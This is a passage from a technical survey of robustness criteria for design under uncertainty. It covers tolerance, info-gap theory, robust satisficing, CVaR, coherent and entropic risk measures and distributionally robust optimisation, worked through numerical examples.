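A, B and C are also the minimax designs for disturbances of size up to 0, 1 and 2, because a design has a tolerance of at least $r$ exactly when its worst-case loss over disturbances up to size $r$ is at most $q$. Minimax optimisation fixes $r$ and minimises the worst-case loss, whereas this approach fixes the limit $q$ and maximises $r$. The analyst therefore has to choose a limit instead of an uncertainty set or a weight on variance. This helps only if the limit is easier to justify, for instance because it comes from a building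 code or the clearance between two parts.

For small errors in the design variable, the worst-case loss is about $f(x)+r|f'(x)|$. Setting this equal to $q$ gives

$$r_q(x)\approx\frac{q-f(x)}{|f'(x)|},$$

so tolerance is roughly the slack below the limit divided by the slope. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$ with a limit of 9.61, the formula gives 0.102 and the exact tolerance is 0.1. At a smooth minimum the slope is zero, and the tolerance is about $\sqrt{2(q-f(x))/f''(x)}$.

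In Kruisselbrink's two-pit loss, changing the limit can move the best design to another region:

| Limit | Narrow pit (7) | Wide pit (5) | Gentle slope (just below 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.19 | none |
| 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The wide pit overtakes the narrow one at a limit of 0.38, and the slope overtakes both at about 1.02.

### Related measures

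A designer who knows the probabilities can instead maximise the threshold probability, $P[f(x,d)\le q]$, which is the chance of staying within the limit. This can rank designs differently from tolerance. Suppose the limit is 7 and a new design, H, has a loss of 9 at $d=-1$ and 1 under the other four disturbances. H meets the limit 80% of the time, but its tolerance is 0 because a disturbance of size 1 can push its loss above the limit. A has a tolerance of 1 but meets the limit only 60% of the time. The threshold probability is more useful when the designer trusts the distribution, while tolerance guarantees that every disturbance up to a certain size is safe.

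Kruisselbrink also defines a safe neighbourhood in which the loss must stay within $q$ of the design's nominal loss, in either direction. The criterion is the radius of the largest such neighbourhood. With $q = 0.5$, C has a radius of 1 and D a radius of 2, so the criterion favours D. Like variance, it favours a steady loss even if that loss is high, and it penalises large improvements. Kruisselbrink notes that designers frequently pair it with a separate objective for the loss itself.

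The stability radius applies to a design that is already optimal under the planned conditions. Berthold, Heller and Seidel (2022), in *The Concept of Inverse Robustness*, define it as the largest $r$ for which

$$f(\bar x,d)\le f(x,d)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every available } x \text{ and every } |d|\le r,$$

where $\bar x$ is the nominal optimum. In other words, the regret of $\bar x$ must not exceed $\varepsilon$. In the table, A is the nominal optimum, and its regret is 6 at $d=-1$ and $d=1$, so its stability radius is 1 when $\varepsilon=6$. Its tolerance at a limit of 6 is 0, because its loss at those points is 7. As with maximum regret, a disaster that ruins every design equally makes no difference.

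Other fields use the term "stability radius" more broadly. In control theory, where it became popular in the 1980s, it can mean the size of the largest neighbourhood in which a system keeps some required property. Tolerance is a stability radius in this broader sense.

### Covering the largest set

Tolerance assumes that the safe disturbances form a ball or interval around the planned conditions. Berthold and colleagues drop this assumption and choose the design together with the set of disturbances that it covers. With the planned conditions at $d=0$, their inverse robust problem is

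$$\max_{x\in X,\;W\in\mathcal{W}} V(W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
f(x,d)\le f^*+\varepsilon & \text{for all } d\in W,\\
g(x,d)\le 0 & \text{for all } d\in W,\\
0\in W.
\end{cases}$$

Here $f^*$ is the lowest possible nominal loss and $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss the designer will accept. The design must keep its extra loss within $\varepsilon$ and satisfy the constraint $g$ for every disturbance in the covered set $W$, which must include the planned conditions. The designer also specifies the collection $\mathcal{W}$ of allowed sets and the measure $V$ of their size.

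If $W$ must be a ball around the planned conditions and $V$ measures its volume, the problem maximises tolerance. If $W$ can be any set and $V$ is its probability, the best $W$ for a given design contains every disturbance that the design can withstand, so the problem maximises the threshold probability. If $V$ counts disturbances, a limit of 4 in the table selects B, which covers four disturbances, over C, which covers three, although both have a tolerance of 1.

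A worst-case problem may have no solution if the uncertainty set is too large. In one of Berthold and colleagues' examples, the loss is $x+d^2$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 2 and must be at least $d$. If $d$ can be anything from 0 to $a$, the worst-case solution is $x=a$, and there is none when $a$ exceeds 2. With a loss budget of 0.75, the solution to the inverse problem is $x=0.5$, which covers disturbances up to 0.5. This answer is the same for every $a\ge1$, so overestimating the range of $d$ does no harm.

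In another example, the loss is $x$ and the design must satisfy $x\ge d^{100}$ for disturbances $d$ between 0 and 1. Covering the whole range requires a loss of 1, but a loss of 0.1 covers disturbances up to 0.977, and a loss of 0.001 covers them up to 0.933. Berthold and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the method leaves out extreme scenarios that would greatly increase the loss. That is reasonable if these scenarios are unlikely or fairly harmless. But a short interval can still have a high probability, and the 2.3% of the range left uncovered at a loss of 0.1 could contain the conditions the designer was worried about.

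Berthold and colleagues solve a problem with two objectives, in which $V$ is the probability of the covered set under a normal distribution. The best design changes as the budgets grow, and it can lose protection against disturbances that the best design for smaller budgets covered.

### A nested evolutionary search

In *Inverse Multi-Objective Robust Evolutionary Design Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, Lim, Ong and Lee built the reversed question into an evolutionary algorithm for designers who know what performance they need but have very little information about the uncertainty.

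The algorithm has one search inside another. The outer search keeps a population of designs and calculates the nominal loss of each. To estimate a design's tolerance, an inner search looks for the highest loss in a small neighbourhood around it. If that loss is within the limit, the algorithm enlarges the neighbourhood by one step and searches again. It stops when the highest loss exceeds the limit, and takes the size of the last neighbourhood that passed as the tolerance. The outer search then prefers designs that no other design matches or beats on both nominal loss and tolerance, and produces new candidates from them.

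With a limit of 0.5 on the two-pit loss, two designs should remain. The narrow pit has a nominal loss of 0 and a tolerance of 0.17, and the wide pit has a nominal loss of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.19. With a limit of 0.25, only the narrow pit remains, because it is better on both objectives.

With 100 designs in each of 50 generations, 10 neighbourhood sizes per design and 50 loss evaluations per size, the nested search needs 2.5 million evaluations. The highest loss can't fall as the neighbourhood grows, so repeatedly halving the range of sizes, instead of using fixed steps, can find the tolerance to one part in a thousand with about ten inner searches. However, an inner search that misses the worst disturbance makes a design look more tolerant than it is.

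On synthetic test functions, Lim and colleagues found that the algorithm converged to a set of designs with different trade-offs between nominal loss and robustness. A 2006 version, which adapted the step size and used fewer evaluations in the inner search, also converged to Pareto-optimal designs on test functions of varying complexity. These results are encouraging for the search method, but tests on artificial functions don't show how robust the chosen designs would be in real use.

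The method requires a centre and a shape for the growing neighbourhood, although Lim and colleagues describe it as assuming no structure for the uncertainty. It does not require probabilities or a maximum disturbance.

### The choice of distance

Tolerance depends on how the designer measures the size of a disturbance. Suppose one design exceeds its limit when the load is off by more than 3 newtons or the temperature by more than 10 degrees. For another, the thresholds are 5 newtons and 4 degrees. If one newton counts the same as one degree, the tolerances are 3 and 4, so the second design is better. But if the load typically varies by 1 newton and the temperature by 4 degrees, the first design is better, because it can tolerate 2.5 times the typical variation and the second can tolerate no more than the typical variation.

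Tolerance also depends on how the separate errors are combined into a single size. Suppose the limit on loss is 1, and one design has a loss of $d_1+d_2$ and another has a loss of $1.6\,d_1$. Their tolerances are 0.71 and 0.63 if size is Euclidean distance, but 0.5 and 0.63 if size is the largest single error, so the ranking reverses. Kruisselbrink recommends a distance that reflects how likely each error is, such as Euclidean distance for independent normal errors and the largest single error for independent uniform ones.

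Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization*, study how the minimax solution changes as an uncertainty set of fixed shape grows. For example, suppose a driver can take a route of five roads with a total cost of 10 or a route of two roads with a total cost of 12. If every road's cost can rise by the same percentage, the first route remains the minimax choice however large the percentage. If every road's cost can instead rise by the same amount $\lambda$, the worst-case costs are $10+5\lambda$ and $12+2\lambda$, and the second route is better once $\lambda$ exceeds two thirds.

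A designer who is unsure how large the uncertainty set should be can calculate the best solution for every size. Chassein and Goerigk show that, in a road network where all costs can rise by the same amount, the list of these solutions never needs more routes than the network has junctions. For some other shapes of the set, the list can grow faster than any power of the network's size.

### How bad a breach is

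At a limit of 1, design B has a tolerance of 1 whether its loss at $d=2$ is 11 or 1,000. The threshold probability doesn't depend on how far losses exceed the limit either. Rockafellar and Royset give an example that we can think of as two bars, each carrying a load of 100. One bar's strength is normally distributed with mean 150 and standard deviation 15, and the other's has a triangular distribution between 98.4 and 175.8. Their text puts the peak of the triangle at 98.4, but it has to be at 175.8 for the two failure probabilities to match.

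Each bar then has a failure probability of about 0.043%, but the normal bar's failures are typically much larger. When the triangular bar fails, it falls short of the load by about 0.5 on average and by at most 1.6. When the normal bar fails, it falls short by about 3.9 on average, and around two thirds of its shortfalls exceed 1.6.

This difference doesn't matter if any shortfall causes total collapse. But if repair costs rise with the shortfall, a designer who looks only at the failure probability misses most of the difference between the bars. Rockafellar and Royset also point out that failure probability is generally not a convex or smooth function of the design variables, which makes the best design much harder to find.

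### Info-gap theory and its critics

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory uses tolerance to make decisions under severe uncertainty. It starts from a best estimate of the unknown conditions and surrounds it with sets $\mathcal{U}(h)$ that grow with $h$, the "horizon of uncertainty". The analyst doesn't know how large $h$ should be. The robustness of a decision is the largest $h$ at which its loss stays within an acceptable limit for all conditions in $\mathcal{U}(h)$.

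The analyst usually plots robustness against the limit for each decision. These curves can cross, as they do for the two pits at a limit of 0.38, so the preferred decision can depend on the limit. Researchers have applied the theory to problems such as vibrations in a cracked beam and the protection of the orange-bellied parrot.

The theory's best-known critic, Moshe Sniedovich, argues that it is a form of Wald's maximin rule. In terms of losses, the argument is that maximising robustness is the same as solving

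$$\min_{x,\,h}\ \max_{d\in\mathcal{U}(h)}\ \varphi(x,h,d),\qquad
\varphi=\begin{cases}-h & \text{if } f(x,d)\le q,\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer chooses a decision and a horizon, and an opponent then chooses a disturbance within that horizon. If any disturbance within the horizon breaches the limit, the opponent will choose it and the designer's loss will be infinite. The designer's best choice is therefore the largest horizon within which no disturbance breaches the limit, and this horizon is the robustness.

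Ben-Haim replies that info-gap is not a worst-case analysis. If the uncertainty has no known bound, the worst possible outcome may be unbounded too. Info-gap aims for a result that is good enough, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing", rather than trying to minimise the largest loss.

The two positions are compatible. The formula above is a minimax problem whose payoff is the horizon rather than the original loss, so an analyst can use info-gap without knowing the worst possible conditions.

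Sniedovich's other objection, which seems more serious, is that info-gap only covers conditions near the estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Suppose the estimated load is 100 but the true load could be anything from 0 to 1,000. One design is acceptable for loads between 80 and 120, and another for loads between 90 and 1,000. Their tolerances are 20 and 10, so info-gap ranks the first higher, although it is acceptable over only 4% of the range and the second over 91%.

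Info-gap is easier to defend as a test of how sensitive a decision is to errors in an estimate than as a way to choose when the estimate is little more than a guess. A defender can argue that the estimate is the best available, and that it is useful to know how wrong it can be before a decision fails. If the true load is almost always within 20 of the estimate, the first design is better. But an analyst who knows this also knows roughly how large the error is likely to be, so the uncertainty is less severe than the theory is meant for.

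### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou proposed robust satisficing in 2023. It also starts with an acceptable loss, but it allows the loss to exceed this limit by an amount that depends on how far conditions have shifted. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, write the problem as

$$\min_{x,\;k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{E}_P[f(x,d)]\le\tau+k\,D(P,\hat P)\ \text{ for every distribution } P.$$

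Here $\hat P$ is a reference distribution, usually the observed data, and $\tau$ is the acceptable expected loss. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, moving a fifth of the probability by 10 units gives a distance of 2. The smallest possible $k$ for a design is its fragility, the maximum amount by which its expected loss can exceed $\tau$ per unit of Wasserstein distance.

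For the table of four designs, suppose the reference distribution puts all the probability on $d=0$. If a design meets the limit at $d=0$, its fragility is the largest value of $(f(x,d)-\tau)/|d|$ over the other disturbances, or 0 if that value is negative.

| Limit $\tau$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | not possible | not possible | not possible |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5 | not possible | not possible |
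| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | not possible |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | not possible |

At a limit of 4, B and C have the same tolerance but very different fragilities. Both exceed the limit at $d=2$, B by 7 and C by 1. Unlike tolerance, fragility therefore accounts for how far the limit is exceeded. Its guarantee also covers every distribution, not just those near the reference, although it weakens with distance from the reference.

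Long, Sim and Zhou suggest setting $\tau$ a chosen percentage above the lowest average loss achievable on the data. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, argue that such a limit can be easier to choose than a set of distributions. For example, people with type 1 diabetes choose an insulin dose after estimating the carbohydrates in a meal, and these estimates are often wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, would need a plausible set of distributions for these errors. Robust satisficing would instead need a safe range of blood glucose, which doctors already use.

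Saday and colleagues also developed an algorithm, RoBOS, that learns an unknown loss from noisy trials and chooses the action with the lowest estimated fragility. Under their assumptions, its total excess over the robust satisficing guarantee grows more slowly than the number of trials, however large the shifts are. Their bound on the total excess over $\tau$ includes the sum of the shifts, because no method can keep the loss within a fixed limit under every shift.

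Li, Xu and Zhan proved some of the first statistical guarantees for robust satisficing. They showed that the lowest achievable fragility is at most $L$, the steepest rate at which the loss can change with the disturbance. Their error bounds suffer from the curse of dimensionality, since with $m > 2$ uncertain quantities, halving the statistical error can take about $2^m$ times as much data. In their experiments, robust satisficing beat ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the data, when samples were small or the distribution shifted. It was also less sensitive to its setting than distributionally robust optimisation.

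Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, avoid this dependence on dimension. If the possible disturbances lie within a bounded region, the statistical error in their bounds shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The bounds apply to the extra loss in the new environment, and the part caused by the shift depends on the method:

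| Method | Contribution of the shift | Added cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $L$ × size of the shift | none |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | $L$ × distance from the new distribution to the protected set | rises with the size of the set |
| Robust satisficing | fragility × size of the shift | rises with $\tau$ |

Suppose $L=10$, the protected set has radius 2, and fragility is 4. For a shift of 3, the contributions are 30, 10 and 12. For a shift of 6, they are 60, 40 and 24. Before the added costs, distributionally robust optimisation has the lower bound when its radius nearly covers the shift, and robust satisficing has the lower bound when the shift is much larger than expected.

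Li, Mao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after including those costs. They favour distributionally robust optimisation when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss, but their simulations of a two-product stocking problem agreed with the theory. They also cite a 2025 result that, for convex losses, the two methods select the same design if the radius and limit are chosen suitably. The methods then differ mainly in which number the designer has to supply, as with tolerance and the worst case.

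They also tested both methods on a network of stock locations where demand was higher than in the training data. Robust policies order more stock at the start, which reduces later transfers and emergency orders. When initial orders were cheap and the designer had greatly underestimated the rise in demand, robust satisficing had the lower total cost. Its advantage shrank as initial orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the designer had overestimated the rise.

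## Criteria between the average and the worst case

Optimising the average treats the assumed probabilities as exact, while optimising the worst case ignores them. Several criteria between these two use the probabilities with some caution. Formulas relate most of these criteria to one another, and in the simplest setting they all reduce to the mean plus a penalty for spread.

### When the criteria agree

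Suppose the loss is linear in the disturbances, $f(x,d)=f(x,0)+g\cdot d$, where the slopes $g$ depend on the design. If the disturbances have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average loss is $\mu=f(x,0)$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{g'\Sigma g}$. Now take as the uncertainty set the ellipsoid $d'\Sigma^{-1}d\le k^2$, which contains the disturbances within $k$ standard deviations of the planned conditions. The largest loss over this set is

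$$f(x,0)+k\sqrt{g'\Sigma g}=\mu+k\sigma.$$

The mean plus $k$ standard deviations is therefore also a worst-case loss. This is why, for small errors in one design variable, the worst-case formula $f+r|f'|$ has the same form as the penalised-mean formula $f+ks|f'|$, and the two are equal when $r=ks$. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$, with normal errors, $s=0.1$ and $k=2$, both formulas give 10.2. The exact mean plus two standard deviations is 10.21, and the exact worst case for errors up to 0.2 is 10.24.

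If the disturbances are also normally distributed, the average of the worst 5% of losses is $\mu+2.06\sigma$. A designer who minimises that average will choose the same design as one who guards against every disturbance within 2.06 standard deviations. The two criteria can disagree when the loss is a curved or discontinuous function of the disturbances, or when its distribution has a long tail, as design B's does.

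### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. Many works state the level as $\alpha=1-\beta$ instead, so "95% CVaR" is the average over the worst 5%. CVaR equals the ordinary average loss when $\beta=1$ and approaches the largest loss as $\beta$ approaches zero.

For the table of four designs, the values are:

| Outcomes averaged | A | B | C | D |
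|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4 | 3 | 4.4 | 9 |
| Worst 60% | 11.67 | 4.33 | 4.67 | 9 |
| Worst 50% | 12.6 | 5 | 4.8 | 9 |
| Worst 40% | 14 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Worst 20% | 14 | 11 | 5 | 9 |

The worst 50% of B's outcomes consists of the 20% with a loss of 11 and another 30% with a loss of 1, so its CVaR at that fraction is $(0.2\times11+0.3\times1)/0.5=5$. B has the lowest CVaR when the fraction is above about 53%, and C has the lowest below that. D never has the lowest, because C's CVaR can't exceed 5.

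Sorting outcomes to find the worst ones would be awkward inside an optimisation, since the order changes with the design. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way around this in 2000. If $L$ is the random loss of a design, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_c\ \Big\{c+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{E}\big[\max(0,L-c)\big]\Big\}.$$

Raising $c$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by $P(L>c)/\beta$ times that amount. The sum falls as long as $P(L>c)>\beta$, so the best $c$ is the threshold where the worst fraction $\beta$ begins. The second term then adds the average excess over that threshold. For B with $\beta=0.4$, the best threshold is $c=1$, and the formula gives $1+(0.2\times10)/0.4=6$, as in the table.

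The optimiser can minimise over $x$ and $c$ together, without sorting anything. If there are finitely many scenarios and the loss is linear in the design variables, the problem becomes a linear program with one extra variable per scenario.

Rockafellar and Royset interpret $c$ as money put aside today to cover future damage. Any damage beyond the reserve costs $1/\beta$ dollars per dollar, and CVaR is the lowest expected total cost the owner can achieve by choosing the reserve. CVaR therefore differs from a penalty on losses above a fixed limit. Suppose one cost is uniformly distributed between −1.5 and 1, and another between −8 and 2. The expected excess over zero is 0.2 for both, but the CVaR of the worst fifth is 0.75 for the first and 1 for the second, because a reserve covers the first cost's moderate overruns more cheaply.

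Banks have often used a quantile instead, under the name "value at risk". At the 90% level, this is the smallest amount that losses exceed at most 10% of the time. It doesn't depend on how large those losses are, and it can also penalise diversification. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, gives the example of two independent investments, each of which gains $1 per dollar with probability 90% and loses $2 per dollar with probability 10%. The results for an investor with $1 million are:

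| Allocation | Value at risk (90%) | CVaR (worst 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| All in one | −$1 million | $2 million |
| Half in each | $0.5 million | $0.65 million |

Splitting the money cuts the chance of losing $2 million from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of losing something from 10% to 19%. Because 19% is above the 10% cut-off, value at risk ranks the split as the worst possible allocation.

An engineering example comes from Rockafellar and Royset, in *Risk Measures in Engineering Design under Uncertainty*. They divide a fixed total cross-section among the seven bars of a truss. The loss is the largest amount by which the force on any bar exceeds its strength, so a negative loss means spare capacity. Bars 1 and 2 are made of a weaker material. Using 100,000 random combinations of load and strength, Rockafellar and Royset minimised CVaR at five levels:

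| Outcomes averaged | Bars 1 and 2 (mm² each) | Other bars (mm² each) | Average loss | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,805 | 1,078 | −125.9 | 0.162% |
| Worst 50% | 1,756 | 1,098 | −125.5 | 0.145% |
| Worst 10% | 1,650 | 1,140 | −122.1 | 0.114% |
| Worst 1% | 1,466 | 1,213 | −109.7 | 0.060% |
| Worst 0.1% | 1,290 | 1,284 | −93.9 | 0.043% |

In this case, optimising for the worst 10% instead of the overall average lowers the average spare capacity by only 3% and cuts the failure probability by about 30%. Optimising for the worst 0.1% cuts the failure probability by nearly three quarters, but lowers the average spare capacity by a quarter.

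### Coherent risk measures

In 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed properties that a measure of risk should have. They were thinking mainly of banking rules, but the properties apply to any loss. A measure that has all of them is called coherent.

The first property is that the score of a constant loss should equal the loss itself. The second is monotonicity, which means that a design that is never worse than another can't score worse. The third is that the score of two losses together should be no higher than the sum of their separate scores. The last is scaling, which means that doubling every loss doubles the score.

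| Criterion | Constant loss | Monotone | Combining | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus semideviation (weight at most 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus $k$ standard deviations | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mean plus $\lambda$ times variance | yes | no | no | no |
| Quantile (value at risk) | yes | yes | no | yes |

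The probability of exceeding a limit fails the first test, since a loss that is always 9 scores either 0 or 1. So does an average of rescaled losses. With squared losses, for example, D would score 81.

Rockafellar shows that coherence also preserves convexity. If the loss is a convex function of the design under every disturbance, then a coherent score is convex too. Adding uncertainty therefore doesn't create suboptimal local minima where the optimiser could get stuck, whereas it can when the score is the mean plus $k$ standard deviations.

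The scaling property is the most disputed. A bank with $1 billion in reserves can absorb a loss of $1 billion but not one of $2 billion, so it may reasonably consider the second more than twice as bad. Rockafellar therefore also defines an extended sense of coherence, which drops scaling and replaces the combining property with convexity. Under convexity, a mixture of two positions, such as half of each, can't score worse than the same mixture of their scores.

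Coherence is a minimum standard that many measures meet. Weighted averages of coherent measures are also coherent, so a designer can combine the ordinary average with CVaR. This helps because CVaR alone doesn't account for losses outside the chosen worst fraction. Design E, with a constant loss of 5, ties with C on the CVaR of the worst 40%, although C is never worse and usually better. Giving the ordinary average any positive weight puts C ahead.

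### Doubt about probabilities

Coherent measures have another description, which explains how they relate to the worst case. Every coherent measure $R$ equals the highest expected loss over some set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions:

$$R(L)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathrm{E}_Q[L].$$

Conversely, every such set defines a coherent measure. The set for the average contains only the assumed distribution. The set for the worst case contains every distribution over the possible disturbances, including those that make the most damaging disturbance certain. The set for CVaR contains the distributions that multiply no scenario's probability by more than $1/\beta$.

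In the table of four designs, each disturbance has probability 0.2. With $\beta=0.4$, an opponent can raise any of these probabilities to at most 0.5. Against B, the opponent assigns 0.5 to $d=2$ and the remaining 0.5 to the other disturbances, so the expected loss is $0.5\times11+0.5\times1=6$. This matches the average computed earlier over the worst 40% of B's outcomes.

Royset illustrates the result with two people who always agree on a design's score. "Mr. Averse" trusts the probabilities but dislikes risk, so he compares designs by CVaR. "Ms. Ambiguous" cares only about averages but suspects that any probability could be too low by a factor of up to $1/\beta$, so she scores each design by its average under the most damaging distribution within that limit.

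Distrust of the probabilities and dislike of risk lead to the same choices, but new evidence should affect them differently. In the truss example, a designer who cares about average loss but thinks each scenario could be up to 100 times as likely as assumed should choose the design optimised for the worst 1% of outcomes. Its average loss is −109.7, compared with −125.9 for the design that trusts the probabilities. Rockafellar and Royset attribute the difference of 16.2 to incomplete information, which could help justify work on better probability models. If the designer is cautious because of a dislike of risk, however, better data won't remove that caution.

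The same description shows what goes wrong with the mean plus $k$ standard deviations. We can write this score as a weighted sum of the losses, with weights

$$q_i=p_i\Big(1+k\,\frac{L_i-\mu}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The weights add up to 1, like probabilities, but some of them can be negative, which no set of probability distributions can produce. For design C, the weights on the three losses of 4 become negative once $k$ exceeds about 1.22. At $k=10$ each is about −1.43, so if the weights stayed fixed, raising one of those losses would lower the score.

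Sets of distributions also help a designer who knows only rough probabilities, such as an engineer who knows how often storms come but not which kind to expect. Rockafellar suggests dividing the disturbances into groups and giving each group a probability, without saying how it is spread within the group. The score is the average of the groups' worst losses, weighted by the groups' probabilities. If mild disturbances ($d=-1$, 0 or 1) have a total probability of 0.6 and severe ones ($d=-2$ or 2) have 0.4, B scores $0.6\times1+0.4\times11=5$ and C scores $0.6\times4+0.4\times5=4.4$.

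### Entropic risk

CVaR limits how much the opponent can change each probability. We can instead let the opponent choose any distribution, but charge for moving away from the assumed one. The usual charge is proportional to the relative entropy,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero when $Q=P$ and positive otherwise. If each unit of relative entropy costs $b$, the score of a design is

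$$R_b(L)=\max_Q\ \big\{\mathrm{E}_Q[L]-b\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}.$$

To find the opponent's best choice, differentiate with respect to each $q_i$, with a multiplier $\nu$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

$$L_i-b\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+1\Big)-\nu=0,$$

so $q_i$ is proportional to $p_i e^{L_i/b}$. The opponent raises the probability of each scenario exponentially with its loss. Write $Z=\mathrm{E}[e^{L/b}]$ for the sum of these terms, so that $q_i=p_ie^{L_i/b}/Z$ and $\log(q_i/p_i)=L_i/b-\log Z$. Substituting this into the score cancels the expected losses and leaves

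$$R_b(L)=b\log \mathrm{E}\big[e^{L/b}\big].$$

This is entropic risk. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive it this way, with the signs reversed, for uncertain rewards in training language models from human feedback.

When $b$ is very large, any change is too expensive for the opponent, and the score approaches the mean. When $b$ is very small, changes are almost free, and the score approaches the largest possible loss. Between these limits, expanding the logarithm gives

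$$R_b(L)=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2b}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6b^2}+\dots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed distance from the mean. The first two terms are the variance-penalised score with $\lambda=1/(2b)$. If the loss is normally distributed, all later terms are zero and the two scores are equal. For small errors in a design variable, the variance is about $s^2f'(x)^2$, which explains why the slope remains when an optimiser averages exponentials of the loss.

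For designs B and C, the exact scores and the two-term approximations are:

| $b$ | B, exact | B, two terms | C, exact | C, two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 5.12 | 4.60 | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| 2 | 7.83 | 7.00 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| 1 | 9.39 | 11.00 | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| 0.5 | 10.20 | 19.00 | 4.63 | 4.64 |
| 0.1 | 10.84 | 83.00 | 4.91 | 5.60 |

Under the exact score, the best choice switches from B to C when $1/b$ rises to about 0.14, which means $b$ falls to about 7.1. D is never the best choice, because its score is always 9 and C's can't exceed 5. At $b=5$, the opponent facing B raises the probability of $d=2$ from 20% to 65%. This brings the expected loss to 7.49, and subtracting the penalty of 2.37 gives a score of 5.12.

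The two-term approximation can be too low or too high. At $b=5$ it is too low for B because it leaves out the effect of the long tail, and it doesn't switch to C until $1/b$ is about 0.18. When $b$ is below 1, it gives B a score above 11, B's largest possible loss. It also exceeds C's largest possible loss when $b$ is below 0.2, and it ranks D ahead of C when $b$ is below about 0.026. Hahami and colleagues plot the same failure for ten reward estimates, where the approximation falls below the lowest estimate.

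Entropic risk also distinguishes a rare bad result from a rare good one. Design G, with four losses of 5 and one of −5, has the same mean and variance as B, but at $b=10$, G scores 3.65 and B scores 3.95.

Minimising entropic risk is the same as minimising the average of $e^{L/b}$, since the logarithm doesn't change the order. Entropic risk is therefore also an expected loss on a rescaled axis, and it is monotone. It is coherent only in the extended sense, because it fails the scaling test. At $b=10$, doubling all of B's losses raises its score from 3.95 to 10.23, rather than to 7.90. The parameter $b$ has the same units as the loss.

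A more serious limitation is that the average of $e^{L/b}$ may be infinite. The load on the truss, for example, has a lognormal distribution, whose tail is too heavy for this average to be finite at any $b$. A calculation from 100,000 samples would return a finite number, but it would depend on the few largest loads in the sample. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed cases, and the CVaR of the truss's loss is finite.

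### Choosing the set of distributions

In distributionally robust optimisation, the designer chooses the set of distributions directly and solves

$$\min_x\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathrm{E}_Q[f(x,d)].$$

Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, place distributionally robust optimisation between stochastic programming and robust optimisation. They trace the idea to work by Herbert Scarf and colleagues in 1958 on a shopkeeper who has to order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

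Scarf showed that, for a given order, the most damaging distribution has two possible values. Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the shop orders 100 units. If demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the expected shortage is 10 units, the most that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can produce. Under normally distributed demand it would be about 8, so not knowing the shape of the distribution adds at most about 2 units to the expected shortage.

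Other sets contain every distribution within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a reference distribution, often the observed data. If relative entropy measures the distance, the highest expected loss is

$$\min_{b>0}\ \Big\{b\,\varepsilon+b\log \mathrm{E}\big[e^{L/b}\big]\Big\}.$$

The opponent now has a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ instead of a penalty, and the minimisation finds the penalty rate $b$ at which the opponent would go exactly to that limit. With $\varepsilon=0.474$, the highest expected losses are 7.49 for B and 4.87 for C. For B, the penalty rate is $b=5$, which matches the calculation above.

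One objection is that the criterion treats all distributions in the set alike, however well they fit the data. Qian and colleagues propose weighting each distribution by a Bayesian estimate of its plausibility. The designer can then calculate the expected loss under each distribution and minimise the CVaR of these weighted losses. The result depends less on the least plausible distributions, but the designer has to supply a prior.

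### Worst-case sensitivity

The choice of distance can seem like a technical detail, but it determines which designs count as robust. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show this by studying very small sets. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the highest expected loss over a set of size $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx\mu+g(\varepsilon)\,S,\qquad S=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{V(\varepsilon)-\mu}{g(\varepsilon)},$$

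where $g$ describes how quickly the loss rises as the set grows. Gotoh and colleagues call $S$ the worst-case sensitivity. It measures how fragile a design's average is to small errors in the probabilities, and its formula depends on the set.

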